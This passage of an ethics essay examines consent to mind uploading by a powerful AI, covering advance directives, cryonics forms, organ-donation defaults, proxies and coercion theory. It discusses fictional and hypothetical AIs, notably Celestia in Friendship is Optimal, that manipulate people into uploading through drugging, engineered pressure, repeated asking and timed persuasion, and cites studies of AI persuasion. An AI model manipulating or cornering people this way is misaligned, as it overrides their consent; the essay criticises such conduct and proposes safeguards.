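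Uploading and dementia both look like further examples. Helen, at sixty, is trying to regulate both without knowing what either is like from the inside. Volunteers' uploads could tell her whether they sleep well or miss food, but not what being uploaded would be like for her.

Helen's ignorance of life as an upload does not make her directive invalid. People consent to parenthood in the same ignorance, and, as with Maria, a broad understanding of the procedure is enough. L. A. Paul suggests that we can choose such experiences to discover what they are like, or decline them because we would rather not find out. Helen can make that choice as well as anyone. Samuel, who refuses, is equally ignorant of life as an upload, but he knows the life he is keeping. Paul's argument also assumes that the person who chooses will still exist to make the discovery. If the replacement view is true, the upload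 will be somebody else, and Helen will never find out what its life is like.

### What cryonics organisations ask people to sign

People already sign documents that might lead to their being uploaded one day. Cryonics organisations store bodies or brains at very low temperatures after legal death, in the hope that someone will eventually be able to revive them.

Alcor, a non-profit in Arizona, makes it deliberately hard to cancel a membership on someone else's behalf. Under its *General Terms and Conditions for Cryopreservation Membership*, a member who wants to leave must personally send a registered letter, not act through a lawyer or agent. Two witnesses with no financial interest must state, under penalty of perjury, that they believe the member is competent and under no undue influence. Members also promise not to sign a living will that contradicts the agreement. These rules protect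 members from greedy relatives, but they would also stop a proxy from cancelling for someone with dementia who had come to dread the procedure.

Members' choices bind Alcor loosely. In Alcor's *Cryopreservation Membership Agreement Addendum*, a member chooses whether to preserve the whole body or only the head and brain, and says what should happen if the remains are badly damaged. The form has no question about uploading or any other method of revival. Alcor promises to make good-faith efforts to follow the member's choices, but it keeps "sole and absolute discretion" over whether to follow them and can change the terms on thirty days' notice.

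The American Cryonics Society's *Consent for Cryopreservation* covers revival in more detail. The signer authorises the society to attempt revival when, in its best judgement, this is feasible and in the signer's interests. The signer also accepts the replacement of any body parts, including cells, but the form does not mention software. The listed risks include poverty, loss of freedom, other people's access to private memories, and memory loss severe enough to compromise personal identity. These warnings are unusually frank, but the form is weak consent to uploading, because a signer who expected doctors to repair her body has not agreed to become a program.

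The choice of preservation method can settle the question of uploading without anyone asking the person. Some organisations favour fixing the brain with chemicals. Traditional cryonicists object that fixation is irreversible and gives up on reviving the brain as living tissue, according to an article from the Cryonics Society. Alcor's magazine *Cryonics* (2013) observed that chemical preservation was becoming associated with mind uploading. Anyone who agrees to chemical preservation should therefore decide about uploading at the same time.

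The closest existing model for Helen's directive is the Cryonics Archive's *Advance Directive and Medical Power of Attorney*, written for people who have arranged cryopreservation. It has separate instructions for terminal illness and for irreversible mental disability, names a proxy with two substitutes, and has a space to list relatives who must never act as proxy. That space is there because relatives may act against a member's wishes. According to Alcor, the daughters of a member who died in Florida in 2004 had the body embalmed, against the member's written instructions, before Alcor could reach it. A sign-up guide, *#6: Optional additional steps*, passes on Alcor's advice to record a video explaining one's wishes and to make a new one at least every five years. It adds that hospitals sometimes ignore a living will but find it much harder to ignore a proxy.

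### A sample directive

Helen might write something like this:

> I agree to destructive uploading. I understand that I may die in the scan, and that the upload may be another person or may not be conscious. Scan my whole brain once and run one upload. Do not alter its memories or values without its consent. Scan me only when two doctors who do not work for the AI agree that I have less than a month to live and that no treatment can change this. If I have lost capacity and I resist or say no, stop, comfort me, and ask again on two other days. If I refuse each time, let me die. My sister Ruth is my proxy and may decide anything I have not covered. She may forbid the scan but may not bring it forward. My son may not act for me. While I have capacity, I can cancel this directive by telling anyone. It lapses after five years unless I renew it. It does not bind the upload, who may ask to be paused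 at once and ended after thirty days.

The conditions clause gives Helen a veto after she develops dementia, which settles what to do about the struggle at the door frame. But if the patient with dementia is a different person from the Helen who signed, the patient's silence is not consent, and Helen had no right to consent for her. The five-year limit guards against an outdated directive, but a directive signed just before Helen lost capacity would expire while she had dementia and could not renew it. Her signature also doesn't compel anyone to follow the directive. An AI with as much discretion as Alcor reserves for itself could treat the whole document as advice.

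The timing clause may cause the most trouble. If Helen develops Alzheimer's at seventy and lives to eighty, the AI must wait until the disease has destroyed much of what she wanted to save, and an accurate scan would copy the damage. Scanning her at seventy would preserve far more of her memory, but it would destroy her brain when she might have had ten more years as contented as Margo's.

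## What may be done with people who never formed a view?

Helen's directive may be vague or out of date, but it records a decision. Billions of people have neither accepted nor refused uploading. Some have simply never been asked, such as a farmer who knows of it only from films. An AI could ask him today and his four-year-old niece when she turns eighteen, but a man with a profound cognitive disability will never understand the question, and some isolated peoples have no way of hearing it. An AI that planned to upload everyone might overlook these differences and treat them all alike because none of them has said no.

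### People nobody has asked

In *Opt-out and consent*, MacKay argues that respecting people's autonomy sometimes means asking them in advance about a treatment they may need once they can't decide. The duty to ask applies if asking isn't unreasonably burdensome, there is a real chance the decision will arise, and the choice is likely to matter to them. He imagines a surgeon, Dr Herrera, whose patient Kim might need blood during an operation. Many people in the area are Jehovah's Witnesses, and Herrera doesn't know whether Kim is one. MacKay thinks Herrera should ask before the anaesthetic rather than guess afterwards.

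The farmer's case meets all three conditions. An AI that can scan eight billion brains can presumably also talk with each of those people, and few choices could matter more to the farmer.

Some people will still have no view after a long conversation. A woman who has read about uploading for years and says "I don't know" has not agreed to anything. While she is healthy, the AI can ask again next year. It could also ask what she would want to happen if she were dying and still undecided. She may find that question easier, and if she answers it, she will have chosen her own default.

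### Organ donation and the power of defaults

An advocate of uploading might prefer a general rule about silence. Under an opt-in rule, silence counts as refusal, and under an opt-out rule, it counts as consent. Governments have tried both with organ donation.

Much of the enthusiasm for opt-out comes from a comparison of 11 European countries that the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published in 2003. As Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues recount in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (2024), an average of 98 percent of people in the seven opt-out countries counted as consenting to organ donation, against about 15 percent in the four opt-in countries. The rate was 99.98 percent in Austria and 12 percent in neighbouring Germany.

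These figures count everyone who had not objected, including people who had never thought about it. The difference in actual donors was far smaller. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that opt-out raised the number of donors by about 16 percent, but they compared countries that also differed in their hospitals, religions and habits.

Dallacker and colleagues later tracked organ donation after death in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales before and after each switched from opt-in to opt-out. The odds of donation grew by about 2.7 percent a year under either rule. The switch made no detectable difference. The best estimate was a 1.7 percent fall, with a plausible range from a 6.6 percent fall to a 3.5 percent rise.

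Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared changes in donor rates in six countries that switched to opt-out organ donation between 2000 and 2023 with changes in 18 that kept opt-in. Dead donors rose by 1.21 per million people, which could be chance. Living donors, who mostly give a kidney, fell by 4.59 per million, or 29 percent. The same team's surveys and experiments suggest this is because people volunteer less if they think the new default has already solved the shortage. Results also varied widely between countries. Wales and Argentina each gained about five dead donors per million, while England lost about three, although England switched in May 2020, during the pandemic.

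*Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of English families who agreed to donation fell from 69 percent in 2020 to 57 percent in 2025. The Netherlands went further and put every adult on a register, listing those who did not reply as having "No objection". By January 2026, 24 percent of people were in that category, while 34 percent had registered a yes, 31 percent a no, and 11 percent had left the decision to someone else. Consent among all potential Dutch donors rose only from about 34 to about 36 percent, which could again be chance.

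Not all the evidence agrees. *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?* notes that some studies link opt-out laws to more transplants, and *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) treats presumed consent as one influence among many. Countries that switch to opt-out often improve their hospitals at the same time, so a later rise in transplants may not be due to the law. Changing the default seems to do little by itself.

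The main reason is probably that surgeons do not act on silence alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Donation of Human Organs* explains that doctors in nearly every country ask the family and take nothing if the family refuses, even where the law would let them proceed. In England and the Netherlands, families of people who had stayed silent refused more often than they agreed. An AI would not have to consult anyone's family. If it treated silence as a yes and acted on it, its opt-out rule could have as large an effect as the 98 percent figure once suggested.

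### When silence is consent

Silence can sometimes be real consent. If the chair of a meeting announces that silence will count as acceptance, the people who then say nothing have accepted. Ben Saunders, a political philosopher, thinks opt-out organ donation works the same way if the government has clearly announced the rule and objecting is easy. MacKay replies that people must also understand that their silence counts as agreement. He cites a survey in which only 28 percent of Europeans knew their country's donation rules. In Austria and Spain, both opt-out countries, the figures were 19 and 21 percent.

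An AI could improve on a poster campaign by explaining the rule to the farmer in person and checking that he understood it. But in the same conversation, it could ask him whether he wants to be uploaded.

Gill's *Presumed consent, autonomy, and organ donation* defends opt-out without claiming that silence is consent. As MacKay describes the argument, Gill thinks we respect competent people by leaving their bodies alone unless they give permission. We cannot treat the brain-dead that way, because we have to do something with their bodies, so we should do what they would have wanted. On this view, the best policy is the one that leads to the fewest mistakes about people's wishes, which is opt-out if most people want to donate. MacKay objects that a donor register is for people who are still alive and able to answer.

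Even if Gill is right about organs, his argument doesn't extend to the farmer, who is alive and competent. The AI can leave the farmer alone, and by Gill's own rule it should. Wrongly scanning the farmer may kill him, whereas a surgeon who wrongly takes a dead man's kidney may go against the man's wishes but doesn't shorten his life.

The number of mistakes is also a poor measure when some are so much worse than others. Suppose 100 healthy people have said nothing, and 70 of them would like to be uploaded. Opt-out makes 30 mistakes and opt-in makes 70. But someone whom the AI wrongly leaves alone can speak up tomorrow, while someone whom it wrongly uploads cannot go back. If one wrongful upload is as bad as k wrongful delays, opt-out does less harm only when

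30k < 70, or k < 2.3.

Hardly anyone would say that possibly killing a person is only about twice as bad as making another person wait until he asks.

The bioethicists Robert Veatch and Lainie Ross draw a similar distinction even for the dead. They hold that mistakenly taking organs is worse than mistakenly leaving them, because taking them against someone's wishes violates a right, whereas nobody has a right to become a donor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that doctors treat unconscious patients without consent, although some of them would have objected. That is a good reply about people who can't be asked, but it doesn't apply to the farmer.

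### Making everyone choose

A third system, mandated choice, requires everyone to answer. *An Ethical Defense of a Mandated Choice Consent Procedure* recommends it for organ donation in Australia because individuals would decide for themselves and their families could not overrule them. It looks like the natural system for uploading too, since it would leave far fewer people without a view.

But forcing people to answer may not produce a considered answer. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment with imaginary choices, 42 percent of people agreed to donate their organs when they had to opt in, and 79 percent agreed when they had to answer yes or no. Kessler and Roth (2025), in *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*, repeated the comparison with real decisions, using software connected to the Massachusetts donor register so that participants who signed up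 became donors. Among the 377 who were not yet registered, those who had to say yes or no signed up no more often than those who could leave a box blank. California, New York and Hawaii had changed the question on their driving-licence forms, and overall that made no difference either.

When asked again, about 27 percent of the unregistered participants signed up, while fewer than 1 percent of those already registered withdrew. Many people who had left the box blank were evidently not opposed to donation, so an AI should not treat one blank form as a firm refusal. It also should not badger people until they give in.

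The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that when officials in New South Wales pressed people to choose, many fell back on "no". In New Zealand, where drivers must choose to get a licence, doctors and families often ignore the answer because it does not look like a genuine decision. A hurried answer at a licensing office would not justify slicing up someone's brain. Mandated choice for uploading would need a third option for people who have not decided, and the AI would still need a rule for them. Only an opt-in rule makes mistakes that the AI can correct while the person is still healthy.

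### Deciding for someone who cannot

When a patient cannot decide and has left no directive, a proxy relies on substituted judgement, which means choosing as the patient would have chosen. If there is too little evidence for that, the proxy relies on the patient's best interests. A man with advanced dementia may never have heard of uploading, but if his daughter knows that he distrusted machines and hoped to be buried beside his wife, she could reasonably infer that he would have refused. If he had instead loved gadgets and feared death, she would have weaker grounds for inferring that he would have agreed, because he could still have thought, like Paul, that the upload would be another man.

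People who have never been able to decide may have no wishes to reconstruct. American judges disagreed about this in two well-known cases. Joseph Saikewicz was a 67-year-old with leukaemia who understood about as much as a child of two. In 1977 the highest court in Massachusetts asked what he would have chosen if he could have understood his situation, including that he would never understand why the chemotherapy hurt. It approved withholding the treatment. John Storar was 52, had bladder cancer, and understood less than Saikewicz. In 1981 New York's highest court refused to guess what he would have wanted, repeating a witness's remark that this would be like asking whether, if it snowed all summer, it would then be winter. The court treated him like a young child and ruled that his mother could not stop his blood transfusions.

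The New York judges' doubt applies even more strongly to uploading. A John Storar who could understand the dispute over personal identity would have had a different mind and probably different wishes, so his answer would be very weak evidence about the real Storar.

The remaining standard is the person's best interests. According to its official notes, England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* does not define the term, but requires a decision-maker to weigh all the relevant circumstances, including the person's feelings and values and whether they are likely to become able to decide later. This flexibility is useful when doctors disagree about how much an operation would help. But they all assume that if the operation succeeds, the patient will still exist to benefit from it.

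Daniel, a hypothetical healthy man of thirty with a profound cognitive disability, loves swimming and his sister's company. If the survival view is true, uploading might give him centuries of both. On the replacement view, it would kill him and someone else would enjoy the swimming. On the death view, it would kill him and no one would be there to enjoy it. His sister could know everything about what makes him happy and still not know whether to agree. She can't use the best-interests standard to decide about uploading Daniel until somebody settles whether he would survive. If the answer depends partly on what a person cares about in survival, as Parfit's view suggests, she can't consult Daniel's opinion because he has none.

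An AI might offer to remove Daniel's disability during the upload, but large changes to his memory, understanding and desires would weaken the psychological continuity that was supposed to make the upload Daniel. He has a good life now, and the AI can protect it by ordinary means, which seems a sufficient reason not to upload him.

### Children and the open future

Most children will be able to decide for themselves one day. Until then their parents decide for them, within limits. In 1983 an Ontario court placed a premature baby in the temporary care of a children's aid society so that doctors could give her a blood transfusion her Jehovah's Witness parents had refused. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the decision in 1995. Adults may risk their own lives for their faith, but a baby is too young to have adopted one.

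An advocate of uploading could compare a couple who refuse it for their daughter with these parents. The comparison would be a good one if the girl were dying and everyone accepted the survival view, but not everyone does. The Ontario parents objected to the transfusion on religious grounds, but they did not think it would replace their daughter with another baby. A judge would have to rule on personal identity to overrule parents who think the upload would be another child.

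The limit also applies to parents who are enthusiastic about uploading. If they volunteer a healthy child and are wrong about survival, they have arranged her death. Their willingness to take the risk themselves doesn't exempt them from the limit, just as faith didn't exempt the Witnesses.

Joel Feinberg gave the best-known argument for postponing such decisions in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). He thought adults must hold some of children's rights in trust until the children are old enough to use them. A two-month-old baby cannot walk down the street, but anyone who cut off her legs would already have violated her right to do so later. Destroying a healthy four-year-old's brain would likewise take away her choice about uploading before she could make it. If the AI waits, she can grow up, hear the arguments, and choose either kind of life.

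Feinberg argues for leaving certain decisions to the person whose life it is, not for giving her as many options as possible. So his argument doesn't justify uploading the girl because an upload may have centuries to live and no body to limit her. Those extra options would also help the girl only if she were the one who got them. Nobody can keep every option open for a child. One whose parents call uploading "the killing machine" will probably grow up afraid of it, but she can still change her mind at thirty, whereas an uploaded child could not undo the scan.

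If the girl is dying and no medicine can save her, postponing the choice means she will never make it. The open-future argument then gives some support to uploading, which offers her only chance of a future. Judges have reasoned similarly about blood transfusions. In 1990 an English judge authorised transfusions for a fifteen-year-old Jehovah's Witness with leukaemia, although he and his parents had refused them. The transfusions kept him alive until he was legally old enough to decide. At eighteen he refused again, and died. An uploaded girl could later ask the AI to stop running her, but she could never choose to return to the body she had lost. Parents who had weighed all this could reasonably accept uploading for a dying child, though others could reasonably decline it as long as it is disputed whether a person survives uploading.

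### The emergency rule

Doctors do not wait for consent from an unconscious patient who is bleeding to death. In *Re F*, the House of Lords (1989) had to decide whether doctors could lawfully sterilise a woman who was unable to consent. The judges took it as obvious that doctors may give such patients treatment that is necessary to preserve life or health. Lord Goff, one of the judges, said that it must be impracticable to communicate with the patient, and that the doctor must do what a reasonable person would do in the patient's best interests. Doctors may not use this rule to override wishes that the patient is known to have formed rationally. If the patient will soon wake up, the doctor should do only what cannot wait.

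Nadia, a hypothetical patient, has as strong a claim as anyone to be uploaded without consent. She is thirty and unconscious after a train crash. Her brain will be dead within an hour, and neither surgeons nor the AI can prevent it. She left no directive, and nobody can find anyone who knows her. The AI cannot ask her, and uploading would shorten her life by at most an hour, which she would not experience.

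Even so, the rule does not clearly cover Nadia, because it permits treatment that preserves the patient's life, and people dispute whether uploading does that. She might also have been like Ingrid, who believed that she would survive and did not want to. MacKay thinks we may intervene in someone's body without consent if they cannot consent now or later and have expressed a clear preference for the intervention. He uses this principle to explain why emergency surgery is permissible. Nadia has expressed no preference about uploading. The case for uploading her would be stronger in a society where nearly everyone asked had said yes, since surgeons rely on a similar presumption that strangers want to live. If the AI did go ahead, it should run one unaltered upload, tell the upload at once what had happened, and let the upload decide whether to continue.

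The AI could not apply the emergency rule to everybody, because the rule depends on being unable to ask, however many people are dying. Ageing kills enormous numbers of people every day, and an AI might call that a permanent emergency, but the farmer is ageing too, and he can answer a question. An AI that had neglected to ask people for years could not excuse itself because they were now unconscious. Dr Herrera would have no excuse either if he waited until Kim was under anaesthetic to consider her religion.

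### People out of reach

The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, have driven away most outsiders for as long as records exist. After the 2004 tsunami, the Indian coast guard sent a helicopter to look for survivors, and a man on the beach aimed his bow at it. India forbids visits, partly because common infections could kill islanders who have never been exposed to them.

The islanders have refused visitors, but they have not refused uploading, since nobody has been able to explain it to them. Still, an AI could not upload them without intruding far more than any visitor has tried to. Their case also complicates MacKay's duty to ask. Asking the farmer is easy, but talking to the islanders might itself do them serious harm. An AI could perhaps learn their language from a distance and make itself available if they ever sought contact. Until then, the AI does not have their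 permission, and they are in no emergency that would excuse acting without it.

### The fleshers in *Diaspora*

Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997) describes such an emergency. By the late thirtieth century, most people are software living in computer networks called polises, but biological humans, or "fleshers", still live on Earth. Two polis citizens, Yatima and Inoshiro, learn that colliding neutron stars will flood the Earth with gamma rays within days. They borrow robot bodies, go to Atlanta, and urge a conference of fleshers to move into the polises or at least take shelter. Egan writes in his synopsis that they "meet suspicion and disbelief".

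The fleshers have some reason to be suspicious. People enter a polis through the Introdus, a swarm of microscopic machines that takes a body apart while recording the brain. A hostile diplomat encourages the fleshers to think that the visitors have come to trick or force them into it, and people who wanted to do that might well make up a warning about a gamma-ray burst. Many fleshers reject the warning or act on it too late. The burst destroys the atmosphere, and polis citizens spend the next few years offering to upload survivors who are starving, suffocating or being poisoned.

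Fleshers who hear the offer in Atlanta and turn it down are refusers. Some of them do not believe the burst is coming, so they are wrong about an ordinary fact, as Maria was. But Yatima and Inoshiro have explained the danger to them, which Mill's official had no time to do at the bridge. The visitors may keep showing them the evidence and help them build shelters, which does not require anyone to agree about whether uploads survive. Forcing the Introdus on them would confirm what the diplomat had said.

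The offers made after the burst are justified for a different reason. Someone who refused because she thought the danger was a lie has not yet decided what to do now that the burst has shown that it is real. The rescuers are right to ask her again, and she may still refuse.

Other fleshers never refused because nobody could ask them. They have altered themselves in so many ways that no common society remains, so the fleshers at a conference in Atlanta cannot answer for the rest. The dream apes, whose ancestors bred out speech, could not follow an explanation even if a messenger reached them. Before the burst, shelter would be the better choice for them, since it would protect them whatever view of survival is correct. If shelter failed and they were dying, they would be in much the same position as Nadia, but the decision would be harder because nobody knows whether a creature without speech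 would find life in a polis bearable.

Orlando, a leader of the community in Atlanta, had welcomed Yatima and Inoshiro on an earlier visit. According to the fan-written page *Diaspora (novel)* on the wiki Reboil, Yatima uses an Introdus on Orlando after the storm has mortally wounded him. The emergency rule does not cover a dying man who can still speak, so his rescuer has to ask him. It might cover him if he can no longer speak, but only if he had not already refused. His old friendship with Yatima might make him more likely to agree, but it would not count as consent.

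## Does a right to opt out protect those who refuse?

Yatima and Inoshiro had only a few days to persuade the fleshers. An AI that had promised never to upload anyone without consent might have decades, and by then it might also run the hospitals and the farms. Suppose Paul registers his refusal with such an AI because he believes the upload would be another man. The AI keeps its promise, but it visits him every month to ask again. After eight years, his friends are gone and the nearest doctor is 300 kilometres away, and Paul agrees to be uploaded.

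An opt-out rule is a bad way to treat people who stay silent, but Paul opted out as clearly as anyone could and still ended up in the scanner.

### What a working opt-out needs

Paul has to know that he may refuse, how to do it, and what will happen to him if he does. The AI could explain this on one page, as long as it also admits that philosophers disagree about whether people survive uploading and does not call refusal "choosing death". Paul should also not lose anything he would otherwise have a right to. The AI would be punishing him for refusing if it stopped his pension or moved him to the back of the queue for heart surgery.

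The scanner must be unable to scan Paul if the record shows that he refused. Georgette Malette could sue the doctor who ignored her card, but Paul might no longer exist after a scan to sue anyone. Several organizations outside the AI's control should therefore hold copies of the record, and the scanner should not start if the copies differ or are missing.

People must also be free to change their minds. Since nobody can undo the scan, it makes sense to accept a volunteer's withdrawal at once, in any form, but to be slow to accept consent from someone who has previously refused.

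A right to refuse uploading is of little use if life without uploading is unbearable. In *Import AI 427*, Clark (2025) imagines a future in which a tax on computing power pays for an enormous welfare system and humanity later divides. Some people merge with machines or upload themselves, while others stay unaugmented on Earth, and machine systems watch over both groups. Paul would at least have somewhere to live in that future, but he would depend on the machines almost as much as the uploads would.

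### Consent in *Friendship is Optimal*

The best-known story about an opt-out that fails is *Friendship is Optimal* (2012), by the pseudonymous author iceman. Hanna, who runs a games company, builds an AI to manage an online game and models it on Princess Celestia from the cartoon *My Little Pony*. Celestia's one basic drive is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". She invents a way to upload players permanently into the game as ponies, a process that destroys their human bodies. She may upload them only with their consent.

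TV Tropes' *Friendship is Optimal*, a fan-written guide to the plot, says that the consent need not be informed. Saying the right words is enough, regardless of the speaker's understanding or state of mind. Celestia may not coerce anyone directly, but she may arrange events so that people agree. When a man called Lars objects that this amounts to coercion, she replies that it doesn't under the definition in her program.

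Lars is a businessman who thinks the game is too girly but backs the uploading scheme for the money. As people leave for the game, his money buys less and less. Celestia forces him to talk to her at an uploading centre, where he gets drunk on a single virtual beer, apparently because she has put alcohol into his blood. A furious restaurant owner smashes a statue and threatens Lars with a frying pan. Lars agrees to upload. After a miserable month as a pony, he learns that Celestia could have altered his mind to make him enjoy it, if he had asked. He wants to know why she didn't lead him to ask, then realises that she just has.

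Lars was drunk and under threat, so no doctor or court would accept his consent. Rachel, a girl who runs away from an abusive mother and becomes a filly, is too young to consent. David is a harder case. He is lonely, and Celestia tries to persuade him by telling him that women at college chase only the most dominant men. But he is an adult, he wants the life she is offering, and for all the reader knows, she believes what she is telling him.

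People with essential but unsatisfying jobs leave too, so the world outside the game decays, and within a few decades the human species is extinct. Celestia never breaks her rule, and the last man on Earth refuses her until he dies.

### Utopia or horror?

Gwern, in *MLP*, reports that readers of iceman's story split about evenly between seeing a utopia and seeing a horrifying dystopia. A typical reader thought the ponies' world would be hell but still better than ours. According to TV Tropes, some fans had to be told that the story was meant as cosmic horror. On Goodreads, one reviewer thought humanity had got "pretty much the nicest nursing home in the universe", while another found the story's world no more utopian than the drugged contentment of *Brave New World*. *Varieties of Doom* calls it "quasi-utopian" and points out that the new friends Celestia creates for each upload are full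 people with the same moral worth as the upload.

Much of this disagreement is about whether life after uploading is good. In the discussion of *a tentative dialogue with a friendly boxed super agi*, a short story posted on LessWrong, one commenter called Celestia's world a utopia because he would choose it over this one. The dialogue's author suspected that people who regard an upload as another self will tend to think the story ends well, even if they dislike how Celestia gets there. That position is consistent, but it doesn't settle the question of consent, since the surgeon wronged Sun's patient even though the patient loved his new nose.

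Another Goodreads reviewer asked whether it is coercion if an AI that understands you better than you understand yourself composes the perfect argument, and you then agree of your own accord.

### Threats, offers and baselines

*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* explains that many theories of coercion compare the victim's situation after a demand with a baseline, which is how things would otherwise have stood. In the usual example, a mugger demands a passer-by's wallet. She would otherwise have kept it, so the demand makes her worse off and counts as a threat. The article contrasts this with someone who longs for a first edition of *On Liberty*. The owner can ask a very high price without coercing the buyer, who can walk away no worse off. By this test, a proposal that promises centuries of happiness is an offer rather than a threat, however hard it is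 to turn down.

The difficulty is choosing the baseline. In a 1969 essay on coercion, Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does him a favour. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick thought that where the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat. Alan Wertheimer, in *Coercion* (1987), used a moral baseline throughout. He held that a proposal coerces someone if it would leave her worse off than she has a right to be and she has no reasonable alternative to accepting.

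Suppose the AI could repair the seventy-year-old woman's failing heart but will only upload her. If it repairs everyone else's heart, withholding the repair is a threat on either baseline. If it has never repaired a heart, uploading looks like an offer when the baseline is what the AI would normally do. On Wertheimer's view, whether the proposal is a threat or an offer depends on whether she has a right to the repair. That right would be hard to deny if the AI controls all the medicine and the repair takes it almost no effort. Celestia goes further in withholding care. According to TV Tropes' *Fridge / Friendship is Optimal*, she lets a man die without medical aid while she is still trying to talk him into uploading.

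Lars's case shows that the date of the baseline matters too. The right comparison is with the life he would have had if Celestia had left him alone. By the time she asks him, his money is nearly worthless and a man is waving a frying pan at him, so uploading would improve his situation and looks like an offer if measured from that moment. But it is no more an offer than when a man pushes a passenger off a boat and then sells him a rope.

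Wertheimer's test works for the boat case, because the passenger has a right not to be pushed. It is harder to apply to an AI that corners someone through many separate acts, none of them wrong in itself. Persuading a baker to emigrate violates nobody's rights, and perhaps buying a village shop and closing it doesn't either. But a landlord who buys and closes every shop to drive out his last tenant is surely doing something wrong, and his purpose is what makes it wrong. An AI that empties Paul's town to make him agree to uploading is doing the same kind of thing.

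Having no good alternative does not by itself void consent. A patient who must choose between amputation and death can validly agree to the amputation, since the surgeon did not cause the gangrene. If he had infected her leg to make her agree to surgery, her consent would not excuse him, but she would still need the operation. Similarly, suppose an AI has wrongfully closed Paul's hospital, and he is now dying and asks to be uploaded. Refusing would harm him again. The AI should restore what it took if there is time. If there isn't, it may honour his request as a rescue, but his consent would not excuse the closure.

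None of this quite covers David, whom nobody threatened. White (2017) describes probably the most familiar objection to coercive threats, that the coercer subverts or circumvents the victim's agency. This objection extends naturally to Lars's beer and gives a rough way to sort what Celestia tells David. She addresses his judgement if she gives him reasons he can check and argue with, but circumvents it if she picks the hour when he is loneliest because he will argue less then. A skilled persuader could mix the two so thoroughly that David could never tell them apart.

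### When everyone else leaves

Paul's town could empty without anyone intending to pressure him. His daughter uploads because she wants to, and so do the surgeon and the roofer. Mill would let them cause Paul this loss, and Paul has no more right to stop the surgeon from uploading than to stop his daughter.

Such departures can prompt others. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this mechanism in 1978, using riots as his example. A village of 100 people could empty this way if one wants to upload regardless of what the others do, a second will go once one neighbour has gone, a third once two have gone, and so on up to the hundredth, who will go only when the other 99 have left. Everyone would have consented, yet 99 of them would have stayed if the first had. But if the second villager waits for two departures instead of one, and nothing else changes, only the first villager leaves.

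An AI that knew this could focus on one hesitant villager, and the other 98 would follow without the AI saying a word to them. Paul, who would refuse no matter how many others went, would end up alone in the village.

We can tell deliberate pressure from a side effect by what the AI does when it could easily avoid the harm. If it closes the hospital because only forty patients are left, it should be glad to replace the building with a small clinic and a visiting robot. If it finds reasons to block the clinic, it probably wanted the hospital closed to put pressure on those who refused. Even an AI with no such motive bears some responsibility, because it offered uploading to the whole town knowing what would follow, and it could easily afford the clinic.

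Companionship is harder to provide. Celestia can make new friends for her ponies, but Paul probably wouldn't accept a manufactured daughter. His real daughter's upload could phone him, which might comfort him even if he thinks of her as someone else. But if the AI carries the calls, it could also choose their timing and coach her on what to say. The spin-off story described in TV Tropes' *Fanfic / Friendship Is Optimal* is set after most people have left and civilisation has nearly collapsed. Celestia employs Greg, a former soldier, to reach people who have become willing to upload. By then, their willingness is weak evidence of what they would have chosen in a functioning country.

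### Asking every month

Even with a good clinic next door, Paul might not hold out against enough requests. Suppose he has a 1 percent chance of saying yes each time the AI asks, perhaps because he is drunk, grieving or tired of the subject. If each month is independent of the others, the chance that he has said yes at least once after n months is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

Paul would refuse 99 requests out of 100 on average, but he would be scanned the first time he agreed. With monthly requests, the chance that he has agreed at least once is about 11 percent after a year, about 70 percent after ten years, and 99.8 percent after fifty years.

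Real people differ more than this calculation allows. If half of all refusers would never agree and the other half had a 2 percent chance of agreeing each month, the average chance in the first month would still be 1 percent. After ten years, the AI's persistence would have won over fewer refusers than in the original calculation, but still about 46 percent of them.

The simplest remedy is to ask less often. If the AI asks once a year, Paul's chance of saying yes within ten years falls from 70 percent to just under 10 percent. He could also tell the AI not to raise the subject again. He would lose little, since he could still bring it up himself whenever he liked, and the AI could make an exception if he was dying or if scientists had learned something new about survival.

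With a cooling-off period, a yes would count only if Paul repeated it a month later, without the AI having spoken to him about it in between. If his lapses are independent, the chance that any one request leads to a confirmed yes drops to 1 percent of 1 percent, and the chance over ten years drops to about 1.2 percent. A man who has really changed his mind will still want to upload next month, so he would only have to wait a few weeks. If he might die within days, the wait would have to be much shorter.

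But the cooling-off period protects only against passing moods. If Paul says yes because he is lonely and has no doctor, he will be just as lonely in a month. An independent witness could ask him, with the AI out of the room, what has changed since he last refused, and could find him a doctor before accepting his answer. Even if she turned away only nine out of ten of the yeses that came from a bad day, the ten-year figure would fall from 70 to about 11 percent without a cooling-off period. She would need the power to stop the scan and an income that did not depend on the AI.

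### How far AI systems can shift opinions now

The 1 percent is invented, and a good persuader might raise it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments in which people rated their agreement with statements about British politics before and after a language model tried to persuade them, alongside a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points (41 percent) further than reading a message it had written. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points (52 percent). These figures imply that each conversation moved people by about 10 points in total. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained, or roughly 4 points.

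*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with five classes of human persuader, including professional political canvassers. It covers 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people. Compared with a chat about something non-political, AI changed people's political attitudes more than the human experts did. In one condition, the researchers limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, since a model can otherwise produce far more text than a person.

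People often fail to do what they have come to favour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measures both opinions and actions, and finds that conversations with AI have sizeable effects on political behaviour too.

Ten points would not be enough to move Paul. If he rates uploading at 5 out of 100, one conversation might take him to 15, and most of the change would fade. Monthly conversations might do more. If each added 10 points and 40 percent of the accumulated shift survived until the next, the shift would level off at about 17 points, because

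10 / (1 − 0.4) = 16.7.

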